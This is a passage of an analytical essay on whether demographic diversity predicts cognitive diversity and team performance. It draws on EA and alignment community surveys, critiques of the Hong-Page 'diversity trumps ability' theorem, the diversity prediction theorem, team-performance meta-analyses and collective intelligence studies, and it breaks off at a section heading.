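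The survey also measured psychological traits directly, including personality and moral values. AE Studio trained a statistical model on these scores, and it predicted respondents' positions on alignment questions better than chance. How much a respondent valued individual liberty was the most useful predictor of support for pausing or dramatically slowing AI development. Someone seeking a range of opinion on that question would probably learn more by asking people how much they value liberty than by asking their gender.

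### Research interests and cause priorities

MATS has data on a larger group, the 719 people who applied for its summer 2024 and winter 2024-25 programmes and stated their gender. A comment on AE Studio's LessWrong post *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* compares the percentages of men and women who expressed interest in each research direction. Men's interest exceeded women's by the most in mechanistic interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, while women's exceeded men's by the most in AI governance. A larger share of the women than of the men also expressed interest in cooperative AI, the study of how AI systems can work well with each other and with people.

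A field that leans towards women in this sense may still have more men in it. In a pool of 300 men and 100 women, if 20% of the men and 40% of the women were interested in governance, the interested group would have 60 men and 40 women.

The commenter suggested that the differences might come from academic background. Men make up about 80% of people in software engineering and physics, by the commenter's figures, and women about 60% of those in the humanities. If so, gender is a proxy for discipline, which application forms already record. A programme that wanted more governance researchers could advertise to political scientists of either sex. It would probably recruit more women, but the change in research interests would come from the choice of discipline.

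The Effective Altruism Survey allows a firmer comparison because about 500 women took part in 2024. Rethink Priorities found that women and non-binary respondents tended to rate climate change, mental health and global poverty higher than men did, but these differences were small compared with those between more and less engaged respondents. Highly engaged respondents would give 29.6% of the movement's resources to near-term causes that help humans, compared with 45.8% for less engaged respondents. Men would give slightly more than others to longtermist causes. Allocations did not differ substantially by ethnicity or age.

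A comparison of individual countries showed that Americans' priorities were much like those of people in most other places. People outside the United States had at first seemed to differ from Americans on several causes, including AI risk, but a few countries with unusual results, such as the Philippines and India, had probably produced that difference. A recruiter who merely looked for non-Americans would probably find little extra variety in priorities.

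In *EA Survey 2020*, Moss reported that non-male respondents supported near-term causes more than men did at every level of engagement. Among more engaged respondents, however, there was no gender difference in support for longtermist causes. A selection filter would produce this pattern if people tended to become deeply involved only when they supported longtermist causes, whatever they thought of the others. The same pattern could appear if involvement changed people's views, either because the arguments persuaded them or because they wanted to fit in. A survey that questions people only once can't distinguish these explanations.

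### Gender and philosophical intuitions

Academic philosophy is a harder case because its filter may have selected directly on how people think. Philosophers often test theories against imagined situations, such as one in which a person believes something true but is right only by luck. They ask whether the person really knows it, and treat the answer that seems obvious as evidence. In *Gender and Philosophical Intuition* (2014), Wesley Buckwalter and Stephen Stich gathered studies in which men and women answered such questions differently. They suggested that this might help explain why many women give up philosophy after their first courses. A student who keeps having the "wrong" intuition may conclude that she has no talent for the subject.

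If they were right, philosophy would be losing the people who would have made it more cognitively diverse. Surveys of professional philosophers could not reveal the loss, because the women who stayed would be those whose intuitions matched the men's. Finding no gender difference among people in a field is therefore weak evidence that there was none among the people who might have joined it.

However, the reported gender differences have not replicated well. In *Do Men and Women Have Different Philosophical Intuitions?* (2015), Toni Adleberg, Morgan Thompson and Eddy Nahmias tried to replicate them with 14 scenarios. They concluded that differences in intuition were unlikely to be a significant reason women leave philosophy. Hamid Seyedsayamdost published further failed replications the same year.

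The way Buckwalter and Stich chose their evidence may explain why. They looked for studies in which gender made a difference, and about one in twenty tests of a non-existent difference gives a significant result, so anyone who looks through enough studies will find some. The replications give a reason to distrust differences that researchers found by searching through many results, though they don't prove that men and women have the same intuitions about every case. The three differences that AE Studio reported may have been found this way.

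### The dispute on the EA Forum

In 2021, a writer on the EA Forum defended demographic diversity using ideas from Naomi Oreskes, a historian of science. The writer argued that a more diverse community reaches more reliable conclusions because its members challenge assumptions that others do not realise they are making. The writer also argued that demographic diversity is the best available proxy for diversity of perspective, since nobody can measure the latter directly.

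Several commenters disagreed. One thought organisations could simply ask people for their views on a range of subjects. The same commenter expected more varied perspectives from an economist, a biologist, a nurse, a poet, a police officer and a prostitute of the same race, age and sex than from a demographically mixed group of Harvard-educated lawyers. Another called demographic diversity "one of the worst proxies" for cognitive diversity and thought its main advantage was that it was easy to enforce.

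The writer replied that profession matters, but so do upbringing and the experiences people have because of their sex or race, which are hard to measure directly. The writer also thought that asking people for their views works only if the asker already knows which questions matter. The most useful contribution to a discussion may come from someone whose perspective nobody had thought to look for.

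AE Studio's data suggest that a person's field can be as weak a guide to personality as gender is. EAs outside technical alignment were more agreeable than alignment researchers, and the difference was statistically significant, but the published test result (t = 3.07, with about 375 people) implies that community membership explained only about 2.5% of the variance in agreeableness. Field is a much better guide to specialised knowledge, which is what the commenter's nurse and economist would mainly contribute.

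The critic of demographic proxies later clarified that they considered demographic traits relevant, but far from the best measure. This more modest claim fits the evidence on variation within groups, and the reply about unforeseen perspectives does not refute it. The writer wanted the group of six professions to be mixed in race, age and sex as well.

An EA from a developing country argued that diversity initiatives usually recruit from an elite, liberally educated minority within each under-represented group, whose values resemble those of the recruiters. This selection filter could make a community more international without much widening its range of opinion. Someone else replied that more than half of educated people in rich Western countries are women, so differences in values between countries could not explain why so few women join.

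Using people's backgrounds as a proxy for how they think can also be unfair to them. Members of under-represented groups may be expected to justify their presence by contributing a distinctive perspective, which nobody expects of a man who joins a mostly male team. Rolin and colleagues describe this expectation, which Daniel Steel and a co-author call the "diverse person's burden".

*We are incredibly homogenous*, another EA Forum post, claims more broadly that EA is extremely homogeneous "along essentially all dimensions" and that its institutions select against diversity. This overstates how much EAs agree on priorities. Rethink Priorities reported that in the 2024 survey, over a third of respondents rated climate change near the top, while a similar share thought it should receive little or no funding.

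A critic of the same argument objected that the research it relied on supports diversity in knowledge and ways of modelling a problem, and only where these are relevant to the task. Young entrepreneurs designing a nursing home, for example, would want old people on the team or would need to consult them regularly. A group distributing bed nets might want to work with people from the villages that will receive them. The critic thought EA could often get what it needed by asking such people for their views on specific proposals. That works when the organisers know what to ask, but villagers who take part in the planning can also raise problems the organisers would not have asked about.

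## The mathematical case for diverse groups

People who expect diverse groups to do better often cite two theorems, one about solving problems and one about making predictions. Both assume that the group's members already differ in how they think, so neither depends on whether people's backgrounds predict those differences.

Hong and Page (2004) introduce the first theorem with a hiring example in their paper *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*. An organisation tests 1,000 applicants on a hard problem, and they score between 60% and 90%. It can hire either the 20 highest scorers or 20 applicants chosen at random. Hong and Page give conditions under which they say the random 20 will do better, and sum up the result as "diversity trumps ability".

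### The theorem and its assumptions

In the model, a solver starts from some candidate solution, searches for a better one and eventually stops. A solver's ability is the average value of the solutions it stops at, taken over all possible starting points. The theorem rests on these assumptions:

1. All solvers value solutions in the same way, and one solution is better than all the others.
2. No solver ever makes things worse, and a solver that searches again from where it stopped gets no further.
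3. No solver finds the best solution from every starting point.
4. For every solution except the best, some solver can improve on it.
5. One solver has a higher average than any other.
6. Members of a group work in relay. Each starts where the last one stopped, and the group stops only when nobody can get any further.
7. The recruiter draws from a pool in which the same solver can turn up any number of times, as identical copies.

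Hong and Page prove that, with probability one, there is some group size and some larger pool size for which a randomly drawn group outperforms the same number of the pool's best solvers.

The proof has two steps. As the random group grows, it becomes practically certain to include, for every solution except the best, someone who can improve on it, so the group can stop only at the best solution. As the pool grows, it comes to contain enough copies of the single best solver to fill the entire group of top performers. These copies all get stuck at the same solutions, so the group does no better than one copy alone, which by assumption sometimes fails to find the best solution.

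### Four states and three solvers

Romaniega (2023), in *Fatal Errors and Misuse of Mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem*, gives an example small enough to check by hand. It has four possible solutions, which he calls states, and three solvers. The table shows the state at which each solver stops.

| Start | Value | Solver 1 | Solver 2 | Solver 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.25 | b | a | b |
| b | 0.5 | b | c | b |
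| c | 0.75 | d | c | c |
| d | 1 | d | d | d |
| Average value reached | | 0.75 | 0.6875 | 0.6875 |

Solver 1 is the best, and the other two are equally good. Working in relay, groups of them do as follows.

| Group | From a | From b | From c | From d | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies of solver 1 | b | b | d | d | 0.75 |
| Solvers 2 and 3 | c | c | c | d | 0.8125 |
| Solvers 1 and 3 | b | b | d | d | 0.75 |
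| Solvers 1 and 2 | d | d | d | d | 1 |

The two weaker solvers together outperform any number of copies of the best one, solver 1. Both differ from solver 1, but only solver 2 helps it. Solver 3 adds nothing because it gets stuck at b, just as solver 1 does. Solver 2 has the same average as solver 3, but it raises the score to 1 because it can move from b to c, and solver 1 can then finish.

Romaniega writes that no group without solver 1 can outperform solver 1 in this example. The second row shows that this is wrong, although no such group reaches d from any lower state.

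The example also shows why the theorem requires large numbers. If each solver is equally likely to come up on each draw, a random pair outperforms copies of solver 1 only 44% of the time. A random group of five does so 86% of the time, and a group of ten 98%. In a pool of 100 draws, solver 1 will almost certainly appear at least ten times, so the ten best will all be copies of it.

### A missing assumption and a simple core

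In 2014 the mathematician Abigail Thompson pointed out in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* that Hong and Page's theorem was false as published. The formal version of their fourth assumption requires only that some solver moves to a different solution, not necessarily a better one. In Thompson's counterexample, four solutions have values of 1, 2, 2 and 3. From either of the tied solutions, each solver stays put or moves to the other tied one. The group can alternate between them forever without finding the best solution, and all three solvers together do no better than the best solver alone.

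Page replied in 2015 that the counterexample broke a condition in his book *The Difference*, under which some solvers must be able to find a solution of higher value. Romaniega objects that the book instead requires that no solution except the best be a "local optimum" for every solver. Who is right depends on the meaning of "local optimum", which Hong and Page's paper defines in two ways. The informal account defines it as a solution from which the solver finds nothing better. Both tied solutions are then local optima for every solver, so the counterexample breaks the condition. The formal section defines local optima as the points where a solver stops. A solver that moves from one tied solution to the other does not stop at the first, so under this definition the counterexample does not break the condition.

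Daniel Kuehn, in a 2017 reply to Thompson, thought a simple tie-breaking rule would be enough. Romaniega answers that such a rule would choose between the two tied solutions and never lead to the best one. He is right, but the theorem is easy to repair. Thompson rules out ties, and one can also require that some solver makes a strict improvement.

Thompson's more serious charge is that the repaired theorem is trivial. She illustrates it with six solvers, one for each face of a die. Fifty throws will almost certainly produce every face, so the random group contains all six solvers. Ten thousand throws will produce at least 50 copies of the best solver, so the "best" group is 50 copies of that solver. The theorem then means only that six solvers who together always succeed will outperform one who sometimes fails. Page had called the theorem a logical truth like the Pythagorean theorem. It is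 a logical truth once repaired, but its conclusion follows almost directly from its assumptions, and the proof does not show that those assumptions hold for people.

Romaniega concludes that Hong and Page's theorem requires a more "able" solver who can improve on others' results, rather than diversity. This disagreement is partly about words. In his example, solver 2 has a lower average than solver 1, the solver it helps, so it is more able only in that it can do something at b that solver 1 can't. That is very close to what Hong and Page mean by diversity.

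Hong and Page's theorem is simple, but it can still correct a common mistake. The philosopher Conor Mayo-Wilson compares team selection to choosing runners for a relay race, where the coach should pick the fastest. Many people assume that the best individuals make the best team for any task. On his reading, Hong and Page showed that there is at least one way of modelling problem-solving in which they don't, so the assumption isn't true by definition.

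### Copies and mistakes

The theorem does not apply to the hiring question, because no employer chooses among identical copies of applicants. Copies also behave differently from people. Thompson remarks that ten copies of an algorithm set to paint a house will paint the same wall ten times, while ten people will probably divide up the walls.

Removing the copies can reverse the result. Suppose a recruiter in Romaniega's example has two jobs to fill and only one of each solver. The best two are solver 1 and one of the others, who are tied for second place. If a coin toss decides between them, the expected score is 0.875, compared with about 0.854 for a random pair.

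Hong and Page acknowledge that the identical copies are an artefact of the simple version of their theorem, which has a finite number of solutions. They write that in a more general version, the best solvers are similar but not necessarily the same. Romaniega replies that this similarity comes from a further assumption in the general version, that the top solvers cluster around the best one. If so, Hong and Page assumed, but did not prove, that the best people in a large pool think alike. This may be true of a field in which everyone learned from the same few supervisors, but showing it would require evidence about that field.

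Romaniega's other main objection is to the assumption that everyone is able, meaning that no one ever makes a solution worse. To show how much depends on this assumption, he proves a rival theorem, "ability trumps diversity". It compares a less diverse group that never makes mistakes with a more diverse one in which one member makes a solution worse in one state. He also allows for disagreement by ending the discussion if one member undoes what another has just done. The able group always reaches the best solution, but the more diverse group sometimes doesn't.

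His four states can also illustrate this. A fourth solver, which mistakenly turns c into b and leaves the other states unchanged, could join solvers 1 and 2. Whenever the group reaches c, solver 1 may move it on to d, or the fourth solver may move it back to b. If each is equally likely to act first, Romaniega's rule for disagreements gives the group an average of about 0.84, down from 1, so adding a different kind of solver makes this group worse.

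Romaniega uses his theorem to show that small changes to the assumptions can reverse Hong and Page's conclusion. He does not claim that it describes real groups any better than theirs. Real colleagues can often spot and reject a bad suggestion, which his rule doesn't allow, but they also make more than one mistake. He adds that Hong and Page's assumptions imply that a large enough random group always finds the best solution and unanimously agrees on it, which is implausible for any real committee.

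### Simulations without copies

Hong and Page also ran computer simulations, which contain no copies, so they are closer to the hiring question. Their solvers search a circle of 2,000 points, each with a random value between 0 and 100. Each solver has three step lengths in a fixed order, such as 1, 4 and 11. That solver looks one point ahead and moves there if the value is higher, then does the same for four points ahead, then eleven, and starts again. It stops when none of its steps leads to a higher value.

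With step lengths from 1 to 12, there are 1,320 possible solvers. Over 50 trials, groups of the ten best solvers reached an average value of 92.56, and groups of ten random solvers reached 94.53. With step lengths up to 20, the averages were 93.52 and 96.08. *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities* (Grim, Singer and colleagues, 2019) repeated the experiment with groups of nine on 1,000 sets of values, called landscapes in the paper. The random group won on 97.6% of them.

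However, the solvers in these simulations differ little in ability. In one typical run, the best scored 87.3 alone and the worst 84.3. Choosing solvers at random instead of picking the best lowered average ability by only about 1.5 points, much less than it would among applicants whose scores ranged from 60% to 90%.

Thompson showed that the theorem does not explain these results, because the simulations break its fourth assumption. A solver whose longest step is 20 can get from the second-highest point to the highest only if the highest is among the next 20 points. On a circle of 2,000 random values, the chance of that is about 1%, and otherwise every solver gets stuck at the second-highest point.

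She also argued that the random groups won because they were random. Computer scientists have long known that randomness can improve an algorithm. She built groups that were as diverse as possible by Hong and Page's measure, and they did worse than the median of 200 random groups. In her view, "diversity" was merely a label for the number of places where two lists of step lengths differ, and one could equally call that number "hostility" and conclude that hostility trumps ability.

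In his 2019 paper *Diversity, not randomness, trumps ability*, Daniel Singer answered that groups selected using some other measures of diversity reliably outperform random ones. Grim and colleagues likewise found that groups chosen for high coverage, their term for the range of different step lengths among a group's members, did significantly better than random groups.

The lists that Thompson printed from her own run support this reply. Her ten best solvers include one with the steps 10, 6 and 17 and another with 17, 10 and 6. Hong and Page's measure counts these as completely different because no number is in the same place in both. But the two solvers get stuck at the same points, because each stops only when none of those three steps leads higher. By Hong and Page's measure, her best group had a total diversity of 120 and her random group 131, out of a possible 135. The groups differed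 much more in their step lengths, since the best ten had 10 of the 20 possible lengths among them and the random ten had 19. On a landscape of random values, a group with 10 step lengths gets stuck at about one point in 11, and a group with 19 at about one point in 20.

Thompson was therefore right that Hong and Page had measured the wrong thing. But the random groups did well because they had more ways of getting unstuck, as solvers 1 and 2 did in Romaniega's example. This explains Hong and Page's result better than randomness does.

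### When experts win

Grim and colleagues had a different worry, that the "best" solvers in these simulations are not really experts. When the values are random, a solver that does well on one landscape is no more likely than any other to do well on the next, so the top solvers are merely lucky. Real expertise should carry over to similar problems, so someone who can judge the fuel efficiency of this year's cars should also be able to judge next year's.

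To allow for such expertise, they made the landscapes smoother. They set the height of only some of the points at random and joined these with straight lines, so that neighbouring points had similar values. The smoothing factor is the average distance between the randomly set points. On these landscapes, some solvers did consistently well. Nearly all the best ones had a step of 1, which lets a solver climb a slope. As the landscapes became smoother, more of them also had a step of 12, which can carry a solver across a valley.

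With step lengths up to 12, groups of the best solvers did better than random groups once the smoothing factor passed 4. Their lead was consistent but small. At a factor of 6, for example, they scored 0.760 and the random groups scored 0.756. Over most of the range, then, groups chosen for expertise beat diverse groups wherever that expertise carried over from one problem to another.

Several changes favoured the random groups again:

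- **More methods to choose from.** At a smoothing factor of 8, random groups regained the lead when step lengths could go up to 24. As a rough rule, they did better when the longest step was at least three times the smoothing factor.
- **Working in parallel.** Instead of a relay, all the members can search at once and then start again from the best point that anyone has found. Hong and Page had reported that the choice between these procedures made no apparent difference, but Grim and colleagues found that searching in parallel strongly favoured random groups.
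- **Larger groups.** Small groups benefited more from having the best performers, and large groups from having random ones.

Groups that mixed top performers with random solvers often did better than either kind alone.

If these models apply to research organisations, whether one should favour proven performers depends partly on how well success on one project predicts success on the next. An AI safety team has more reason to hire people who did well on similar work when its next project closely resembles its last, and more reason to look for someone with a different method when every standard method has failed.

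The models are probably not precise enough to support more than this. *When Does Diversity Trump Ability (and Vice Versa) in Group Decision Making?*, a simulation study of groups choosing between two options, also found some conditions that favoured diversity and others that favoured ability. In *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving*, Reijula and Kuorikoski (2022) replicated Hong and Page's circle model and a related model that uses binary strings. They concluded that diversity may sometimes beat ability, but that neither model gives reliable evidence of when, or even whether, it does.

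### The diversity prediction theorem

The second theorem states that when a group averages its members' predictions, the squared error of that average equals the members' average squared error minus the variance of their predictions. Hong and Page treat this variance, the average squared distance of the predictions from their mean, as the group's diversity.

Suppose that the true value is 20 and three people estimate 10, 16 and 40. Their average is 22, so the group's squared error is 2², or 4. The members' squared errors are 100, 16 and 400, which average 172. Their squared distances from 22 are 144, 36 and 324, which average 168. The theorem holds:

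4 = 172 − 168

The proof takes a few lines. Let s be one member's prediction, c the group's average and θ the truth. A member's error is then the sum of two parts:

s − θ = (s − c) + (c − θ)

Squaring both sides gives

(s − θ)² = (s − c)² + 2(s − c)(c − θ) + (c − θ)²

Averaging the equation over all members turns the left side into the average squared error. On the right, the first term becomes the variance, the middle term disappears because the distances above the average cancel those below it, and the last term is the group's squared error. Subtracting the variance from both sides gives the theorem.

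Because variance cannot be negative, the group's squared error is never larger than the average of its members' squared errors, however inaccurate their predictions are.

Adding diversity does not necessarily reduce the group's error, because the equation calculates diversity and average individual error from the same predictions, and changing a prediction generally changes both. Romaniega quotes the political theorist Hélène Landemore, who wrote that one more unit of diversity reduces collective error by as much as one more unit of average ability. That would be true if diversity could change while the average individual error stayed the same. The table shows what happens to the three estimates after various changes, with the truth still at 20.

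| Estimates | Group's average | Average individual squared error | Diversity | Group's squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 16, 40 | 22 | 172 | 168 | 4 |
| 10, 16, 70 | 32 | 872 | 728 | 144 |
| 10, 16, 34 | 20 | 104 | 104 | 0 |
| 10, 16, 40, 14 | 20 | 138 | 138 | 0 |
| 10, 16, 40, 30 | 24 | 154 | 138 | 16 |

Replacing the estimate of 40 with 70 more than quadruples the diversity and makes the group's squared error 36 times as large. The group still does better than its members do on average, as it must, but two of the three members' own estimates are more accurate than the group's. Replacing 40 with 34 reduces both the diversity and the group's error, the latter to zero.

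The last two rows each add a fourth person to the original group, one estimating 14 and the other 30. Both estimates are 8 away from the group's average of 22, so they produce the same diversity. But adding the 14 eliminates the group's error, while adding the 30 quadruples it. A newcomer who disagrees with the group helps only by moving its average closer to the truth, and the group can't tell whether that has happened until it knows the answer.

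In a lecture that Romaniega quotes, Page said that a large collective error requires low diversity, but the row with the estimate of 70 is a counterexample. He was more careful in a later book, *The Diversity Bonus*, where he warned that choosing the three people with the most diverse predictions makes even less sense than choosing the three most accurate ones.

### Values, communication and demographic diversity

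Both theorems assume that everyone has the same goal. If members have different values, they may undo each other's work even if nobody makes a mistake. *Can scientific communities profit from evaluative diversity*, a paper on models of science, objects that such models usually assume that scientists with the same evidence will agree on how good each approach is, although in practice they sometimes disagree.

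Hong and Page's model also leaves out communication. In the model, one solver can immediately use another's result. But Hong and Page note that people who represent a problem differently may have trouble understanding one another's solutions. They suggest that firms might therefore want employees who represent problems in similar ways but search for solutions differently.

Neither theorem includes anything corresponding to gender, ethnicity, age or class. A solver is a rule for getting from one solution to another, and a predictor is a number. Hong and Page state that their paper is only about differences in how people represent and try to solve problems, and the University of Michigan's press release on the paper, *Diverse group is the best solution for problem-solving tasks*, makes the same distinction. Hong and Page find it plausible that such differences are related to race, gender or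 age, but warn that demographically diverse groups often have more conflict and less trust.

Others have been less cautious. Grim and colleagues list papers that cite the result as evidence that recruiting more people from under-represented groups will advance computer science, biomedical research and other fields. The result also appears in a brief to the US Supreme Court about diversity in the armed forces. Grim and colleagues argue that it does not show that having more women in science will lead to more discoveries, just as their own results on smooth landscapes do not show that it will lead to fewer.

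To draw conclusions about demographic diversity from the theorems, we would need to know how often people from different backgrounds get stuck in different places or make errors that cancel out. Where background only weakly predicts how people think, recruiting by background will seldom find the particular difference a team lacks. Only measurement can show how demographically diverse teams perform in practice.

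## What studies of teams have found

Most measurements of diverse teams come from workplaces. Researchers record how much the members of each team vary in some trait and how well the team performs, then calculate the correlation between the two. There are hundreds of these studies, and their results often conflict. For example, one large study of United States federal agencies linked an ethnically diverse workforce to better performance, while another linked it to worse performance.

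Wallrich and colleagues pooled more of this literature than anyone before them. They searched in 13 languages, screened about 50,000 sources and kept 615 reports, which contain 2,638 correlations between diversity and team performance. Their study was a registered report: reviewers accepted the plan before systematic data collection began, which left little room to adjust the hypotheses to suit the results.

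| Kind of diversity | Correlations | Average r | Variance explained (r²) | 80% credibility interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic | 1,105 | 0.014 | 0.02% | −0.178 to 0.205 |
| Cognitive | 747 | 0.020 | 0.04% | −0.171 to 0.212 |
| Job-related | 786 | 0.042 | 0.18% | −0.150 to 0.233 |

On average, demographic diversity accounts for about 0.02% of the variation in team performance. If diversity and performance both follow bell curves, the more demographically diverse of two randomly chosen teams would perform better 50.4% of the time. For job-related diversity, the figure is 51.3%.

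All three averages are statistically significant, but with this much data even a tiny correlation can be. Wallrich and colleagues therefore also tested whether the averages were too small to matter. They had decided in advance that a correlation was of interest only if it explained more than 1% of the variance in performance, which requires an r above 0.1 or below −0.1. They used an equivalence test, which assumes that the true average is at least that far from zero and rejects the assumption if it makes the observed data very unlikely. They could reject it for all three kinds of diversity. With a stricter limit of 0.05, they could still reject it for demographic and cognitive diversity but not for job-related diversity, whose average could plausibly be as high as 0.058.

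Wallrich and colleagues acknowledge that the limit of 0.1 is a matter of judgement. An organisation that could make its teams more diverse at no cost might welcome an even smaller gain.

The demographic average is the least secure of the three. It narrowly loses statistical significance without the 23 papers in which automated checks found reporting errors. Significant negative correlations also seem to be missing from the published literature. Wallrich and colleagues estimate that only about a third of the expected number for demographic diversity have been published, with an uncertainty range of 13% to 73%. The true average may therefore be closer to zero than 0.014, or slightly negative.

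### How much the averages hide

The credibility intervals in the table are much wider than the confidence intervals for the averages. The confidence interval for the demographic average runs from 0.001 to 0.026. A credibility interval describes how much the true correlation varies from case to case, after setting aside chance errors, and should contain 80% of cases. If the true correlations for demographic diversity follow a bell curve, their standard deviation is about 0.15, ten times the average. The correlation with performance would then be negative in about 46% of cases, and it would be above 0.1 or below −0.1 in about half of all cases.

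So demographic diversity could often make a difference even though the average is near zero. But knowing only that one team is more diverse than another is almost no help in predicting which will do better.

Differences between samples account for only 1.7% of the variation in the correlations between diversity and team performance, while 91.7% is among correlations from the same sample. A single study may, for instance, correlate diversity in gender, age and tenure with both sales and supervisors' ratings. The choice of trait and performance measure seems to matter much more than which teams the researchers studied. The data therefore give little support to the idea that only some organisations know how to benefit from diversity, though a team's circumstances could still determine which kinds of diversity help it.

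None of the circumstances that Wallrich and colleagues had planned to test explained as much as 5% of the variation. They could not test whether it matters that the organisation values diversity or that team members feel safe speaking up, both of which theorists consider important, because few studies reported either and those that did always described favourable conditions. Diversity had a more negative link with performance in countries where people accept large differences in power. They suggest that sharing authority within a team may help different views emerge, but they had too little data on individual teams to check.

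### What the meta-analysis can say about research teams

Cognitive and job-related diversity were more positively linked to performance on complex tasks than on simpler ones, but demographic diversity was not. Wallrich and colleagues classed a task as highly complex if it required postgraduate education or extensive professional expertise, so the category includes professional sport as well as science.

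In research and development teams, the average correlation for all kinds of diversity together was 0.058, compared with 0.020 in other teams. The difference came mainly from job-related diversity. When researchers measured creativity or innovation, the average was similar, at 0.056, and both cognitive and job-related diversity contributed. A correlation of 0.058 explains only about a third of 1% of the variance. A research manager could reasonably see these results as a weak reason to mix people with different functions, but they give no comparable reason to expect demographic diversity to improve a team's output.

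The rest of the data are less relevant. Top management teams supplied 43% of the data, and researchers often judge these teams by their company's financial results, which depend on so many other things that a weak correlation is unsurprising. The average correlation was 0.011 when researchers used a company's financial performance and 0.033 when they used other outcomes.

Most of the evidence on cognitive diversity is about proxies, since about 32% of those data concern level of education and another 28% concern people's degrees. A weak proxy can hide a strong effect. Suppose that variety in problem-solving methods had a correlation of 0.3 with performance, and that variety in degrees had a correlation of 0.2 with variety in methods. If degrees had no other connection with performance, researchers who recorded only degrees would find a correlation of

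0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06

The meta-analysis is therefore weak evidence against the benefit that Hong and Page's theorem describes, but better evidence that employers won't get much of it by hiring people with different degrees.

The demographic data mostly concern gender (38%) and age (35%). Only 9%, or roughly 100 correlations from workplaces worldwide, concern race or ethnicity. Wallrich and colleagues looked for studies of neurodiversity and team performance and found none.

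Nearly all of these studies are observational, so they can't show that diversity caused any difference in performance. Successful companies may be able to recruit more widely, for example. Gender diversity had a small positive correlation with performance, and Wallrich and colleagues speculate that this reflects better use of talent. An employer that considers women whom others overlook has more good candidates to choose from. The benefit would then come from hiring able people, and could be just as large if all the women worked in the same team.

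Experiments could settle such questions, but they are rare and mostly take place in artificial settings. One exception is a 2017 field experiment in which student teams started real companies. Teams whose members varied more in cognitive ability did better, whatever their average ability. The experiment looked at differences in ability rather than in methods or knowledge, so it doesn't directly test the case for cognitive diversity.

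Most studies also assume that each increase in diversity has the same effect. But a little diversity might help while a lot makes cooperation difficult, or a lone newcomer might have no influence until others join. Of the 534 English-language reports, only 33 tested for a nonlinear relationship. The most common hypothesis was that moderately diverse teams do best, though only one of these reports properly tested whether performance falls beyond some level of diversity.

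### Earlier meta-analyses and two opposed mechanisms

Earlier meta-analyses also found average correlations close to zero. Van Dijk and colleagues (2012) pooled 146 studies and found −0.02 for demographic diversity, which was not statistically significant, and 0.05 for job-related diversity. Triana and colleagues (2021) found −0.01 for diversity in personality, values and culture. Smaller meta-analyses found averages further from zero. Hülsheger and colleagues (2009), with only 23 correlations, reported 0.15 for job-related diversity and −0.13 for background diversity.

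The average for demographic diversity has thus moved from slightly negative to slightly positive. Wallrich and colleagues expected the average to rise over time as prejudice declined, but they found no such trend among the studies they pooled. The change may instead reflect which studies each group of researchers included.

Many theorists think the averages are small because diversity sets off two opposing processes. One is information elaboration, in which members share, discuss and combine what they know. The other is social categorization, in which people sort their colleagues into "us" and "them" and tend to trust and cooperate more with their own side. If both happen at once, their effects on performance could roughly cancel out.

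Traylor, Dinh and colleagues looked for both processes in *It's about the process, not the product* (2024), a meta-analysis of 406 correlations from 38,304 teams. Teams with more demographic diversity had more social categorization, as the theory predicts, but they found no support for a link between demographic diversity and information elaboration.

This result is some evidence against the idea that mixed teams benefit from exchanging perspectives. Background is only weakly related to ways of thinking, so colleagues from different backgrounds may know much the same things and have little new to tell each other. They may also have different knowledge but not share it. However, failing to find a link is weaker evidence than showing that there is none.

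Demographically diverse teams do not perform worse on average, which suggests that diversity does more than cause division. Triana and colleagues likewise found that diversity in personality, values and culture was associated with more conflict and poorer teamwork but not with worse performance. Some of this conflict may be harmless, or even useful when it makes people explain assumptions they would otherwise leave unspoken. Wallrich and colleagues also remark that researchers have mostly studied how diversity could do harm, so its benefits may be less well documented.

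### Collective intelligence

Other researchers have studied what predicts a group's performance. Psychologists have long known that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and they summarise this tendency as a single factor called general intelligence. Woolley and colleagues (2010), in *Evidence for a collective intelligence factor in the performance of human groups*, reported that groups have a similar factor.

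According to Harvard Kennedy School's summary, Woolley and colleagues randomly assigned 699 people to 192 groups of two to five. The groups worked on varied tasks, such as thinking of uses for a brick, solving visual puzzles, discussing a moral problem and planning a shopping trip. Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on the rest, and a single factor accounted for about 43% of the variance in scores. This factor correlated at only 0.15 with members' average intelligence.

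Groups had higher collective intelligence when their members took more equal turns speaking and scored higher on Reading the Mind in the Eyes, a test of social perceptiveness in which people judge emotions from photographs of eyes. Groups with more women also did better, but this was because women scored higher on the test. Among groups with equal scores, the share of women did not predict performance.

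*Quantifying collective intelligence in human groups* (Riedl, Kim and colleagues, 2021) combined 22 studies with 5,279 people in 1,356 groups and again found a general factor of collective intelligence. How a group worked together was the strongest predictor of this factor, followed by members' individual skill and then the group's composition. The share of women was again a significant predictor, and social perceptiveness mediated the relationship.

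On this account, gender is only a proxy for social perceptiveness, which an organisation can test directly. Teaching a team to work together better might help more than choosing its members by either trait, because Riedl and colleagues found that group process was important.

### More women or more diversity

These findings are often cited as evidence for gender diversity, but an all-female group has no gender diversity. Colvin (2014), in *Women make groups smarter*, a column for Fortune, pointed out that the results contradicted the usual argument for mixed groups, and wrote that adding a man to an all-female group made it "dumber". The researchers, Woolley and her co-author Thomas Malone, were more careful about the extreme case. In an interview quoted in a trade article, *Study: Gender diversity is essential for collaborative excellence*, they said that more women had been better so far,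 but that early evidence suggested performance "may flatten out at the extreme end".

The Blau index shows how the share of women and gender diversity come apart in a group of five.

| Women in the group | Share of women | Blau index for gender |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0 |
| 1 | 20% | 0.32 |
| 2 | 40% | 0.48 |
| 3 | 60% | 0.48 |
| 4 | 80% | 0.32 |
| 5 | 100% | 0 |

A group's gender diversity rises with its share of women until women make up half the group, then falls. It is therefore hard to tell from a study of mostly male teams whether a benefit comes from having more women or from having a more even mix. This would be a problem in AI alignment, where few researchers are women. Either explanation would be a reason to add women to an all-male team, but for a team of four women and one man, the first would be a reason to add a woman and the second a reason to add a man.

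### Disputes over the collective intelligence factor

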